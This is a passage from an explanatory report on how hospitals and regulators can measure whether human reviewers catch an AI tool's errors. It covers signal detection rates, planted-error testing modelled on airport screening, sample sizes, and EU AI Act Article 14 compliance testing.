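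The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The comparison between the periods before and after the tool arrived was not randomised, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres used random assignment only once the tool was in place, when the date of the examination determined whether a colonoscopy was done with or without it. Critics also pointed out that the centres performed many more colonoscopies after the tool arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when working without a tool they had come to expect, which would be easier to reverse.

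The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct, but either would be a problem for oversight. To catch an adenoma that the tool has missed, a doctor has to search as carefully as she would without it. Regular practice without the tool might preserve that ability, but it takes time and gives up the tool's help for those patients. Doctors could instead practice on past cases with known results, which would put no patient at risk.

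## How to measure whether reviewers catch errors

To find out whether its radiologists can still recognise the CT tool's mistakes, a hospital needs to measure how often they overrule the tool when it is wrong and how often they do so when it is right. It needs both rates because a radiologist who rejected every flag would catch all the false ones, but her patients would get no benefit from the tool. The hospital can calculate these rates only from cases where it knows the right answer.

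### Detection and false overrides

The detection rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false-override rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that she rejects or changes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to understand what these rates depend on. Psychologists use the theory to study how people pick out a faint signal from background noise.

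In a review, the signal is a wrong output. Each output gives the reviewer some evidence that something is wrong, and wrong outputs usually give more of it than correct ones. But a correct flag can look doubtful and a false one convincing, so the two kinds overlap. The reviewer overrides an output when the evidence against it passes a threshold that she has set, perhaps without noticing. The theory separates her ability from her threshold:

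d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% has a z of 0, 84% has about 1, and 16% has about −1. Discrimination, d′, is how far apart wrong and correct outputs appear to the reviewer. It is zero if she overrides both equally often. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold for overriding. A positive c means she leans towards accepting outputs, and a negative c towards rejecting them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies these measures to language models that check recommendations, points out that an overseer's accuracy can change because it distinguishes wrong outputs from correct ones better or because it rejects outputs more readily.

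Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewer A catches 30 of the wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 38 of the 950 correct ones. Reviewer B catches 10 and wrongly overrides 58. Each reviewer overrides 68 outputs, so a manager who looked only at the override rate would see 6.8% for both.

A's detection rate is 60% and her false-override rate is 4%. The z values are about 0.25 and −1.75, which gives a d′ of about 2.0. B's rates are 20% and 6.1%, with z values of about −0.84 and −1.55, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. Their criteria are about 0.75 and 1.19, so both lean towards accepting.

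If every caught error is corrected and every false override creates a new error, 58 errors remain after A's review and 98 after B's, compared with 50 without any review. A is much better than B at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but she still leaves more errors than the tool would have made alone. She sees 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so even a 4% false-override rate creates 38 new errors.

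For some tasks, it is too optimistic to assume that reviewers correct every error they catch. A doctor who deletes a wrong drug from a drafted letter may replace it with another wrong drug. When more than one wrong answer is possible, a test should count rejections and successful corrections separately.

### When some errors cost more than others

A missed brain bleed usually does more harm than an unnecessary second scan. If each error the reviewer misses is *k* times as harmful as each false override, her review reduces harm when *k* is greater than the number of false overrides divided by the number of errors caught. That ratio is about 1.3 for A (38 divided by 30) and 5.8 for B. If *k* is 10, both reviews are better than none, even though each adds more errors than it catches.

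The table also includes two versions of A with the same d′ of 2.0 but different thresholds. One overrides only when she is nearly certain (c of about 1.5), and the other needs less certainty to override (c of 0).

| Review | Wrong outputs caught (of 50) | Correct outputs overridden (of 950) | Errors left | Harm if a missed error counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
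| B | 10 | 58 | 98 | 458 |
| A | 30 | 38 | 58 | 238 |
| A, nearly certain | 16 | 6 | 40 | 346 |
| A, slight doubt | 42 | 150 | 158 | 230 |

If all errors are equally harmful, A should override much less often than she does. She would then catch only 16 errors, but the total would fall to 40, which is about the lowest a d′ of 2.0 allows when 5% of outputs are wrong. If missed errors are ten times as harmful, overriding that rarely would make her review worse, and the version of A who overrides at a slight doubt does slightly better than A does now. The hospital should agree on a value for *k* before it sees the results. Otherwise it can pick one that makes its current arrangement look good.

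The two measures also point to different remedies. A reviewer with a suitable threshold but a low d′ cannot tell errors from correct outputs well enough, and changing her incentives will not help much. According to Gaube and colleagues, the relevant cues may be missing from her screen, or she may fail to notice them or misread them. A reviewer with a high d′ who lets errors through may recognise many of them but still accept the output because rejecting it takes two minutes and a telephone call. In that case, the department should make rejection easier.

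Both formulas assume that the evidence for right and wrong outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, which is rarely exactly true. They also give no usable result when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Analysts commonly add half a case to the count and one case to the total to avoid this. With small samples, this correction can change the result noticeably, so a hospital should always report H and F alongside d′.

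### Whether the advice changed the answer

A high detection rate doesn't show how the reviewer reached her answers. She may have judged the output critically, or she may have known the answer before she saw it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. They count only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ in correctness, and calculate two ratios, whose formulas *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates:

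- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she changed to the right answer;
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her right answer.

In the knee study by Wang and colleagues, each clinician read every scan both with and without the tool, so their reliance on it can be roughly calculated. Relative AI reliance was about 97%, meaning that when clinicians were wrong on their own and the tool was right, they almost always took its answer. Relative self-reliance was about 76%, meaning that when they were right on their own and the tool was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

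Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI both start out wrong, because a right final answer would then have little to do with relying on either. These cases matter for oversight, however. They made up nearly a quarter of the knee readings in which the tool was wrong, and including them lowers the share of right answers from 76% to 67%. A hospital that reported only relative self-reliance would overstate how well its reviewers protect patients from the tool's errors.

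Asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI's flag also changes the review. The veterinary radiologists who answered first held on to their answers. If a hospital's staff normally see the flag at once, the hospital would be testing a procedure it doesn't use. It could instead collect the unaided answers in a separate session some weeks earlier or later, as the knee study did, with the order of the sessions randomised so that practice doesn't favour one condition.

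Reporting the two ratios separately, one for adopting correct advice and one for resisting wrong advice, shows trade-offs that an average hides. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given example-based explanations were better at adopting correct advice than people given feature-based ones, but worse at resisting wrong advice than people given no explanation. Both effects had wide uncertainty ranges. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations improved overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but did not measurably improve how often people caught errors. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

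Most research on these measures involves people with no special knowledge of the task. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novices. Eight studies also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither rate measures whether people were right to do so. Asking reviewers how much they trust a tool doesn't measure this either, because people can trust a system that agrees with them without being able to tell when it is wrong.

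### The reviewer, the AI, and both together

Comparing the joint performance of the reviewer and the AI with that of the AI alone shows whether the reviewer adds anything, and comparing it with that of the reviewer alone shows whether the AI does. Langer and colleagues' report on the 2025 oversight seminar includes performance with and without oversight among the proposed measures. Many experiments leave out the AI's score on its own, so they can show that the AI helped people but not that people improved on the AI's results.

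In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that reported scores for people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results from different tasks, they expressed differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

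The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. When sorting pictures of birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

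The problem persists with newer AI systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). But only 171 of the results included the AI's score when working alone, and in those, people with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

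AI agents searched for these papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The results agree with the earlier analysis, which people compiled, so a serious mistake in the overall direction is less likely. In both analyses the results varied greatly between experiments, and an average over tasks such as sorting birds cannot predict how radiologists will do with a bleed detector.

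The analyses also draw mostly on experiments that counted how often people chose the right option. That count doesn't measure oversight, because a review that lowers it may still prevent the few errors that would kill someone. The hospital should therefore test its radiologists without the tool as well. If the tool is clearly better than they are at finding a certain kind of bleed, the hospital has reason to suspect that their overrides do more harm than good there, and should check.

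### Simulations and randomised comparisons

A simulation gives the hospital the most control. The hospital selects past scans with known diagnoses, including some that the tool got wrong, and asks radiologists to review them on their usual work screens. The answers don't affect any patient's care, and every radiologist can see the same cases. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes studies of this kind, in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect problems and correctly override wrong outputs.

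Errors are easier to catch in a quiet room with no telephone than on a night shift, so the simulation should reproduce the normal pace and interruptions and run long enough for attention to fade. Even then, the radiologists know they are being tested, so their detection rate is probably closer to their best than to their performance on an ordinary day.

The hospital can use the same method to compare two interfaces. It assigns reviewers at random to one or the other and gives both groups the same mix of right and wrong outputs. Alternatively, each reviewer uses both interfaces in random order, with enough time between sessions to forget the cases.

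Signal detection measures let the hospital tell better judgement from greater caution. In the earlier example of a new screen, the radiologist at first rejected three of ten wrong flags and two of 90 right ones, giving a d′ of about 1.5. If she then rejects six wrong flags and still two right ones, her d′ rises to about 2.3. If she rejects six wrong flags and ten right ones, her d′ stays at about 1.5 and only c changes, from about 1.3 to 0.5.

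### A second reading of real cases

To learn whether reviewers catch errors in ordinary work, the hospital can have a second expert read a sample of their finished cases. The second expert must not see the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision, since either could sway her. The sample has to include outputs that reviewers accepted, because the missed errors are among them.

Suppose the hospital does this for reviewer A. It sends all 68 overridden outputs to the second reader, who confirms that 30 were wrong. It also sends her a random 200 of the 932 outputs that A accepted, and she finds four errors. Scaled up to all 932, that suggests about 19 missed errors and a detection rate of 30 out of 49, or 61%. This estimate is close to the truth, but partly by luck. Four errors in a sample of 200 are consistent with a total of about seven to 47 missed errors, so the detection rate could be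 anywhere from 39% to 80%.

When errors are rare, second reading is inefficient because the second reader spends nearly all of their time on outputs that were fine. Its big advantage is that it tests reviewers on errors the tool actually made, during their normal work. It also suits ambient scribes if the hospital has kept the recording, because a second clinician can compare the signed note with what the patient said.

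### Planted errors in airport screening

Airports have long used a quicker method called threat image projection. While a screener is at work, software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If she reports the item, she sees a message that it was a test. If she lets the bag through, the message shows what she missed. QinetiQ, a contractor that has supported the UK scheme for over 20 years, says on its page *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that the UK regulates the use of these images for cabin baggage. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed people who monitored radar screens and inspected industrial products.

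Maguire and Dunn planned a US trial that comes closer to reviewing AI. The scanner combined CT images with automatic detection of explosives, and screeners had to distinguish harmless bags that set off the alarm from real threats. A radiologist who decides whether a flagged white spot is blood does much the same job. But a projected bomb that triggers the alarm tests only whether the screener dismisses a correct alarm. To measure whether radiologists catch the tool's errors, the hospital also needs to insert scans on which the tool flags something harmless and scans with a bleed that it does not flag.

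Airports do this mainly because real threats are rare. Screeners detect fewer threats when threats seldom appear, and researchers attribute the drop to a shift in response tendency. After hours of harmless bags, a screener wants more evidence before she stops one, which in signal detection terms means her criterion, c, rises. If the same happens to radiologists who work with a very accurate tool, a simulation with many wrong outputs will overstate how often they catch errors at work.

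Projected threats partly counteract this, because they make threats more frequent and give screeners feedback they almost never get in real work. The test therefore improves the performance it measures, so a hospital that planted errors for a month and then stopped could not assume that its reviewers would keep catching errors at the same rate.

Continuous testing also reveals changes that a single test would miss. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a research newsletter on airport security, describes a study of projected threats in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The first drop was 2%, and the decline became steeper as the shift went on. A hospital could use the same kind of data to decide how long a radiologist should review flags before taking a break.

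The method also seems to measure how well screeners detect real threats. At one European airport, screeners' results on projected threats predicted their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

### Planting errors without harming patients

Seeding errors is riskier in a hospital than in baggage screening, where a bag with a projected gun can wait while the screener reads a message. A seeded error in a hospital could reach a patient, so the hospital must first be able to prevent that. The safest method is to add an old scan with a known diagnosis to the radiologist's list, under a fictitious name and with the tool's wrong result. If she accepts the result, the software has to reveal the test and remove the case before any alert goes to the surgeons. The hospital should try out this process with the connected systems switched off.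 It should also limit the number of tests, because each one takes time from a real patient, and a surgical team that has prepared for a fictitious bleed may respond more slowly to the next alert.

This works for scans because a radiologist usually has never met the patient, but it works badly for ambient scribes. A doctor would immediately notice a note about a consultation she never held, so the hospital would have to plant the error in a real patient's note. If the software then failed to remove a false "no known allergies", the test could harm the patient. Simulated consultations and second readings are better choices for such tools.

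Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. Secret tests could destroy the goodwill that makes people report a tool's faults. Radiologists who expect a test may check more carefully, which is good for patients, and the results still fairly describe normal work as long as the tests continue. But if radiologists can recognise the planted cases, the detection rate is a poor measure of how well they catch real errors. They might recognise an old scan by its image quality or an implausible patient number.

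Invented errors can be easier to spot than a tool's own mistakes. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of items that represent the threats screeners have to find, and taking account of how difficult each image is. A bomb seen from an unusual angle in a crowded bag is harder to find than the same bomb in an empty one. For the CT tool, the library would need thin bleeds, blurred images and scans of patients who have had brain surgery.

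A hospital would do better to build this library by running the tool on several thousand archived scans whose outcome later became clear, and collecting the cases in which the tool was wrong. If it used only errors that its radiologists had reported, the test would leave out the ones that everybody misses.

All of this requires someone to know the right answer. A later scan can show whether a patient had a bleed, but if only patients whose flags the radiologist accepted are scanned again, the hospital learns which flags she wrongly accepted but not which she wrongly rejected. It therefore has to follow up a sample of both accepted and rejected flags. For many other outputs, the best available answer is a panel's judgement, and experts disagree about how a letter to a patient should read or whether an omission matters. The hospital can restrict the main test to outputs on which the panel agrees,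 but the detection rate then applies only to clear errors.

Unfairness is harder to test for. Langer and colleagues point out in their account of signal detection that anyone testing whether people notice unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness. A reviewer who applies a different but defensible standard would appear to miss errors.

### How many errors a test needs

The precision of a detection rate depends on the number of wrong outputs in the test. The number of cases matters only because it determines how many wrong ones there are. For a rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, with 95% confidence, the usual approximation is:

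n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

If the hospital expects reviewers to catch about 80% of errors and wants to measure that rate to within 10 percentage points, it needs about 62 wrong outputs. With seeded errors, it can plant all 62. If it waits for the tool to make mistakes instead, it needs about 1,240 cases if the tool is wrong 5% of the time, or about 6,200 if the tool is wrong 1% of the time, and somebody has to establish the right answer for every case.

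These figures are correct only if each decision is independent of the others, and decisions by the same person usually aren't. A hospital learns less about its radiology department from ten decisions by one radiologist than from one decision by each of ten. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the sample by 1 + (*b* − 1) × ρ, where *b* is the number of wrong outputs each reviewer sees and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's decisions are. With ten errors per reviewer and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the hospital needs about 118 errors spread over 12 reviewers. At a natural error rate of 5%, it would take about 2,360 cases to get that many errors.

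The errors need variety too. The simulation by Biro and colleagues produced 80 decisions on faulty drafts, but they concerned only four different errors.

Comparing two screens takes more wrong outputs. To have an 80% chance of showing that a new screen raises the detection rate from 60% to 80%, the hospital needs roughly 80 wrong outputs with each screen, before any allowance for clustering. To show a rise from 70% to 80%, it needs about 290 with each.

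Scores for individual reviewers are the least reliable. A radiologist who catches eight of ten seeded errors could have a true detection rate anywhere between about 49% and 94%. Data from the European airport suggest that about 100 projected threats give a moderately reliable score for one screener, if the threats are hard enough. At one seeded error per shift, a radiologist would need about five months of full-time work to reach that number. A department can learn a lot about its overall performance in a few weeks, but it shouldn't use those results to discipline anyone.

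### What the logs can show

Most hospitals have none of this, but they do have logs of how often reviewers override the tool, how long they spend reviewing and how much they edit. These figures take almost no effort to collect, so it is worth knowing what they can be used for.

The override rate mixes the two rates that the hospital needs to separate. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong:

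override rate = e × H + (1 − e) × F

An override rate depends on both how often the tool is wrong and how often reviewers catch its errors, which is why reviewers A and B could have the same rate. If an independent test has measured the tool's error rate, though, a low override rate limits the share of errors that reviewers could be catching. When the tool is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers override only 1% of its outputs, they cannot be catching more than a fifth of its errors, even if every override is correct. A high override rate supports no such firm conclusion, because it could come from a poor tool, a suspicious reviewer, or a clinician who prefers her own wording.

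Changes in the override rate over time can also be informative. If the rate halves in the month after the department adds twenty scans to each shift, reviewers may have stopped checking, or a software update that month may have made the tool more accurate. The hospital can't tell which from the log alone, so it has good reason to plant some errors and see whether reviewers catch them.

A very short review time can show that nobody read an output, but review time alone cannot confirm that someone read it. A hospital that has run a simulation could use it to measure how long its reviewers take when they catch errors, then look more closely at review sessions that are much shorter.

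Edit counts are poor evidence that doctors catch errors, because a doctor can edit a draft and leave its error in, as some physicians in Biro's simulation did. The counts do show which parts of a draft doctors change, which can help the supplier improve the product. A long run without any edits, however, suggests that a doctor is missing errors. If a hospital's scribe made errors as often as those Fox and colleagues tested, a doctor who signed 20 drafts in a row without changing a word would almost certainly have signed at least one that was wrong.

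## Whether compliance with an oversight requirement can be tested

Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so a hospital that has measured how often its radiologists catch the CT tool's errors still doesn't know whether that rate complies with the law. Anyone who checks compliance has to decide what counts as evidence.

### Checklists and empirical tests

Langer and colleagues describe approaches to compliance testing that range from simple checklists to empirical tests of overseers.

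A checklist turns each requirement of Article 14 into an item for an auditor to tick off. Langer and colleagues give three examples: the overseer has been made aware of her tendency to overtrust AI, she has been adequately trained on what the system can and cannot do, and there is a stop button. An auditor could probably check all three in an afternoon by reading the training records and looking at the screen. But a hospital whose radiologists never use the stop button would get the same ticks as one whose radiologists use it well.

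A longer checklist could cover more of what makes oversight work, such as the skills an overseer needs or the maximum length of a shift. Langer and colleagues point out that items could be added indefinitely. Even a very long checklist would describe how oversight is arranged without showing whether it stops errors.

Researchers are still developing checklists of this kind. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, turn Articles 9 to 15 into guiding questions for companies that build recruitment software. They developed the questions with staff at a bank and leave empirical evaluation to future work. They also point out that any item about a system's limitations can be hard to satisfy, because a company that builds its product on another firm's language model may not be able to get the technical information it needs to tell recruiters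 about the system's weaknesses.

An empirical test shows whether overseers catch errors, but it needs people trained in psychology or a related field to design it and interpret the results. Reliable conclusions may require several studies. The results may also not apply to other settings. For example, a test of radiologists who review one scan at a time is weak evidence about recruiters who review a ranked list of applicants.

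Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if an audit relies on reasons the organisation gives afterwards. Suppose a hospital gives radiologists ten seconds to check an AI tool's result for each scan, and a patient dies because a radiologist accepted a wrong result. The hospital can say that emergency patients need fast decisions. If it had allowed two minutes and a patient had died waiting, it could have said that accuracy came first. An auditor can avoid relying on such explanations by asking for a target that the hospital wrote down before it started using the tool, and for the results since then.

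### Tests for three of the abilities in Article 14

The table applies both approaches to the CT tool. The pass criteria are examples, and their numbers do not come from the AI Act or any guidance on it.

| Ability | Checklist item | Performance test | Illustrative pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's limitations | The radiologist has completed training on the tool's known weaknesses | She sees 20 scans without the tool's results, ten of them of a kind on which it often fails, and marks those on which she would distrust it | She marks at least eight of the ten and no more than two of the others |
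| Remain aware of automation bias | Somebody has told her that people tend to over-rely on automated outputs | Radiologists read the same scans with and without the tool's results, in random order and some weeks apart | When the tool is wrong, their accuracy is at most five percentage points lower than without it. When the tool is right, their accuracy is no lower than without it |
| Override an output | The screen has a reject button, and a written rule lets her use it without a superior's consent | Radiologists work through a simulated shift that includes false flags and missed bleeds, using a test copy of the hospital's connected systems | They correct at least 80% of the wrong results and overturn at most 5% of the right ones. Every rejected flag cancels the surgeons' alert within two minutes |

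For the first ability, the training record shows only that the radiologist attended. The test shows that she knows the tool often fails on patients who have had brain surgery, but she may not think of this at the end of a night shift. The test also covers only the weaknesses the provider has already found.

The test for the second ability measures behaviour, although the AI Act refers to awareness. Knowing about automation bias doesn't always stop a radiologist from following a wrong flag, and an expert can resist wrong flags without having heard of it. Asking reviewers about their awareness would be a poor substitute for the test, because the clinicians in the knee study denied that the tool had misled them. Testing behaviour is better because behaviour determines what happens to the patient, but a provider could object that the Act requires providers only to enable awareness.

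For the third ability, the hospital would pass the checklist item even if nobody used the button. The simulation would reveal this problem if radiologists let wrong results through, and it would also reveal an alert that nobody can recall. But a radiologist in a simulation doesn't have to telephone an irritated surgeon or worry about a lawsuit. The hospital also needs second readings of real cases to find out whether she overrides the tool in ordinary work.

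An override criterion that seems strict can still be wrong for a particular tool. If a tool read 1,000 scans and got 50 wrong, radiologists who only just met the criterion would correct 40 errors and overturn about 48 right results. If the tool got only ten scans wrong, they would correct eight errors and overturn about 50 right results. Their review would reduce harm only if missing an error caused more than six times as much harm as overturning a right result. A single pass mark for all high-risk systems would therefore make little sense. A regulator could instead require each provider to justify a pass mark based on how often its tool is wrong and how much harm each kind of error causes.

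### What standards and official guidance ask for

So far, no binding rule under the AI Act requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the Act at the Commission's request, and these could change that in practice. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that once a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform with the relevant requirements. If the standard contained an easy test of oversight, passing that test could be enough to earn the presumption.

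The draft prEN 18229-1 originally covered human oversight, logging and transparency, and VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) still described it that way in February. The standards bodies have since split it up. CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that Part 1 now covers only logging, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists transparency as Part 2. Human oversight is now Part 3, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN published this draft on 7 August 2026, with a public enquiry until 7 October.

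The contents list in DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a clause headed "Testing for automation bias", separate from the clause on awareness. The draft therefore goes beyond a duty to tell reviewers that automation bias exists. Other clauses cover overload, the time people have to react, and the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. But the clause on testing takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed method, and its heading doesn't show whether providers must measure how many errors people catch or only carry out some kind of test.

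CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure that lets an AI standard skip the formal vote if the public enquiry has a positive outcome. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If Part 3 skips the vote, a weak test could remain in the first published version even if psychologists objected to it during the enquiry. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission in November to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

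ISO and IEC are preparing a separate document, ISO/IEC 42105. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists the draft's title as "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems" and the end of its enquiry period as 16 February 2026. Guidance normally consists of recommendations, so an organisation probably could not fail a test described in it. Following an international standard also does not by itself give a provider the AI Act's presumption of conformity.

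Spain's AI supervisory agency has described the most concrete test. In a non-binding guide to Article 14, AESIA (2025) recommends a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer runs it before the system goes live and during staff training, then analyses how people respond. In one example, the software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one, so the test covers correction as well as detection.

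The guide sets no pass mark and does not ask deployers to count false overrides, so a doctor who rejected every recommended dose would do well on the test. AESIA also limits forced errors to test environments, because a forced error in live use could lead to a real mistake.

AESIA's list of technical documentation has 32 entries. They include manuals describing the forced error mode, but no record of how people performed. A provider and a deployer could therefore complete the list without any test results.

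The TechDispatch briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions) recommends basing the design of oversight on empirical evidence and adding "awareness checkpoints" to an operator's normal work. These can include simulated anomalies that the operator has to deal with, so they would test people under more realistic conditions than AESIA's forced errors. But the briefing doesn't interpret the law or set a detection rate.

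The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, explain which systems count as high-risk but not how to test oversight. Under the guidelines, involving a person does not stop a system from being high-risk, so it is not a way to avoid the oversight duty (Mondaq, *EU AI Act*, 2026). The guidelines will not be binding, but authorities are expected to use them as a benchmark, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

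### What medical-device usability tests would reveal

Medical-device manufacturers already test whether people can use their products safely. The main international standard is IEC 62366-1, and the FDA issued similar guidance in 2016. The FDA asks manufacturers to identify critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if a user performed them wrongly or not at all. Representative users then carry out these tasks under realistic conditions while observers record their mistakes and look for the causes. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each user group.

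For the CT tool, such a test could reveal that radiologists confuse the reject button with the one that opens the next scan, or that they misread the percentage next to a flag. But it would reveal over-reliance only if the manufacturer treated rejecting a wrong result as a critical task and included wrong results in the test. If every output were correct, a radiologist who accepted them all without looking would make no mistakes.

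A test with 15 people is good at finding common problems but poor at measuring how common they are. If 20% of radiologists would accept a particular false flag, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the 15 will accept it. But if none of them accept it, the share of all radiologists who would could still be almost 20%.

These usability tests are also short, and the product is often new to the participants. Over-reliance may develop only after weeks of correct outputs, so the tests would be better at finding a screen that misleads people from the first day than at finding habits they develop later. Manufacturers could retest some of the same people after three months of use. They already recruit clinicians and set up simulations, so adding wrong outputs would be a fairly cheap improvement.

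### Who could test what

The provider is in the best position to test the product before sale. It controls the screen, knows many of the tool's errors and can recruit radiologists from several hospitals. It could test whether they understand the output and catch errors in a simulation, and whether the controls work. VDE notes that the provider must verify oversight measures as part of its risk management and include an assessment of them in the technical documentation. An inspector could therefore look for test results there, although the Act does not specify what kind of assessment is required.

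The provider cannot know how many scans a hospital will give each radiologist, or whether its surgeons will receive a recalled alert. The hospital has to test both with its own staff and systems. The hospital may not have enough examples of the tool's errors, so the provider should supply them with the correct diagnoses. AESIA's division of work would make this possible. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that some causes of automation bias lie in the deployer's workplace, and authorities would miss these if they tested only the provider's product.

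Both the provider and the hospital have a reason to choose easy errors. An independent auditor could bring cases that neither has seen before, and could check whether the test results match the records of ordinary work. TechDispatch recommends regular external audits that also examine training, the interface, and how uncritically operators follow the system. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases.

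That figure is a reason to investigate, but an override rate does not show whether the officers caught the system's errors. To find out, an auditor would need to examine the outcomes of individual cases, and an outcome is hard to interpret when police protection may have prevented the violence the system predicted.

### Updates, new staff and small organisations

A test covers one version of a tool and the people who reviewed its outputs at the time. Suppose radiologists have learned that the CT tool mistakes surgical clips for blood. An update fixes this but makes the tool miss more thin bleeds. The tool may be more accurate overall, but the radiologists still watch for an error that no longer occurs and may not expect the additional missed bleeds.

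If the provider releases an update every month, repeating the full test each time would be too expensive. The provider could instead run each new version on a fixed set of archived scans, which requires no reviewers. If the new version makes different kinds of errors, or if the screen has changed, the hospital should test its radiologists again. AESIA similarly recommends paying special attention to training and evaluation when a new version arrives.

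Staff turnover makes test results out of date more gradually. If a department replaces a quarter of its radiologists each year, about 44% will have joined since a test given two years ago. New radiologists could take a short test when they start, and the department could test a sample of the whole team each year.

Small organisations have fewer people to test and less money for testing. Langer and colleagues worry that uncertainty about compliance will be particularly hard on small businesses without a compliance department and may discourage them from using AI. Even the draft standard on oversight costs at least €105.20, according to DIN.

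A small clinic would get an imprecise result even if it could afford the test. If its three radiologists each reviewed 20 wrong outputs, it would have 60 decisions, but decisions by the same person tend to be alike, so the 60 might give only as much information as about 21 independent ones. A detection rate of 80% would then have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Clinics that use the same product and screen could pool their results, with the provider or a professional body organising the test. Each clinic would still have to check its own workload and that overrides take effect.

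### Testing for fairness

A later scan can reveal a bleed, but nothing comparable shows whether a shortlist of job applicants was fair. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified for a job, but only 20 of 100 from another are. If a recruiter selects all the qualified applicants and no others, she selects the two groups at different rates. To equalise the rates, she has to reject some qualified applicants or accept some unqualified ones.

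If an organisation tests against one definition, the result applies only to that definition. Langer and colleagues ask whether a fairness-monitoring tool succeeds if it detects only one type of violation, and the same question applies to a human reviewer.

A company could also test whether reviewers pass on a system's bias, as Adam and colleagues did in their crisis-line experiment. It could vary the applicants' race or religion in otherwise similar job applications and compare recruiters' decisions. This test doesn't require agreement on who deserves the job, but it would not detect a reviewer who treats every group equally badly, or an irrelevant job requirement that excludes many people from one group.

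### Rules about the process and rules about results

The law could regulate how organisations set up reviews or require reviewers to achieve certain results. There is a good case for rules about the process, because a hospital can know in advance whether it complies and an inspector can check many hospitals quickly. If a hospital gives radiologists too little time to open the images, a rule on minimum time could prevent harm before anyone has measured how many errors the radiologists miss. Such rules can also apply where people disagree about the right answer, as with fairness.

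Requiring a certain test result can also create bad incentives. A hospital that had to reach a high detection rate could choose obvious errors for the test or encourage its radiologists to reject more flags, including correct ones. Measuring false overrides would expose the second tactic but not the first.

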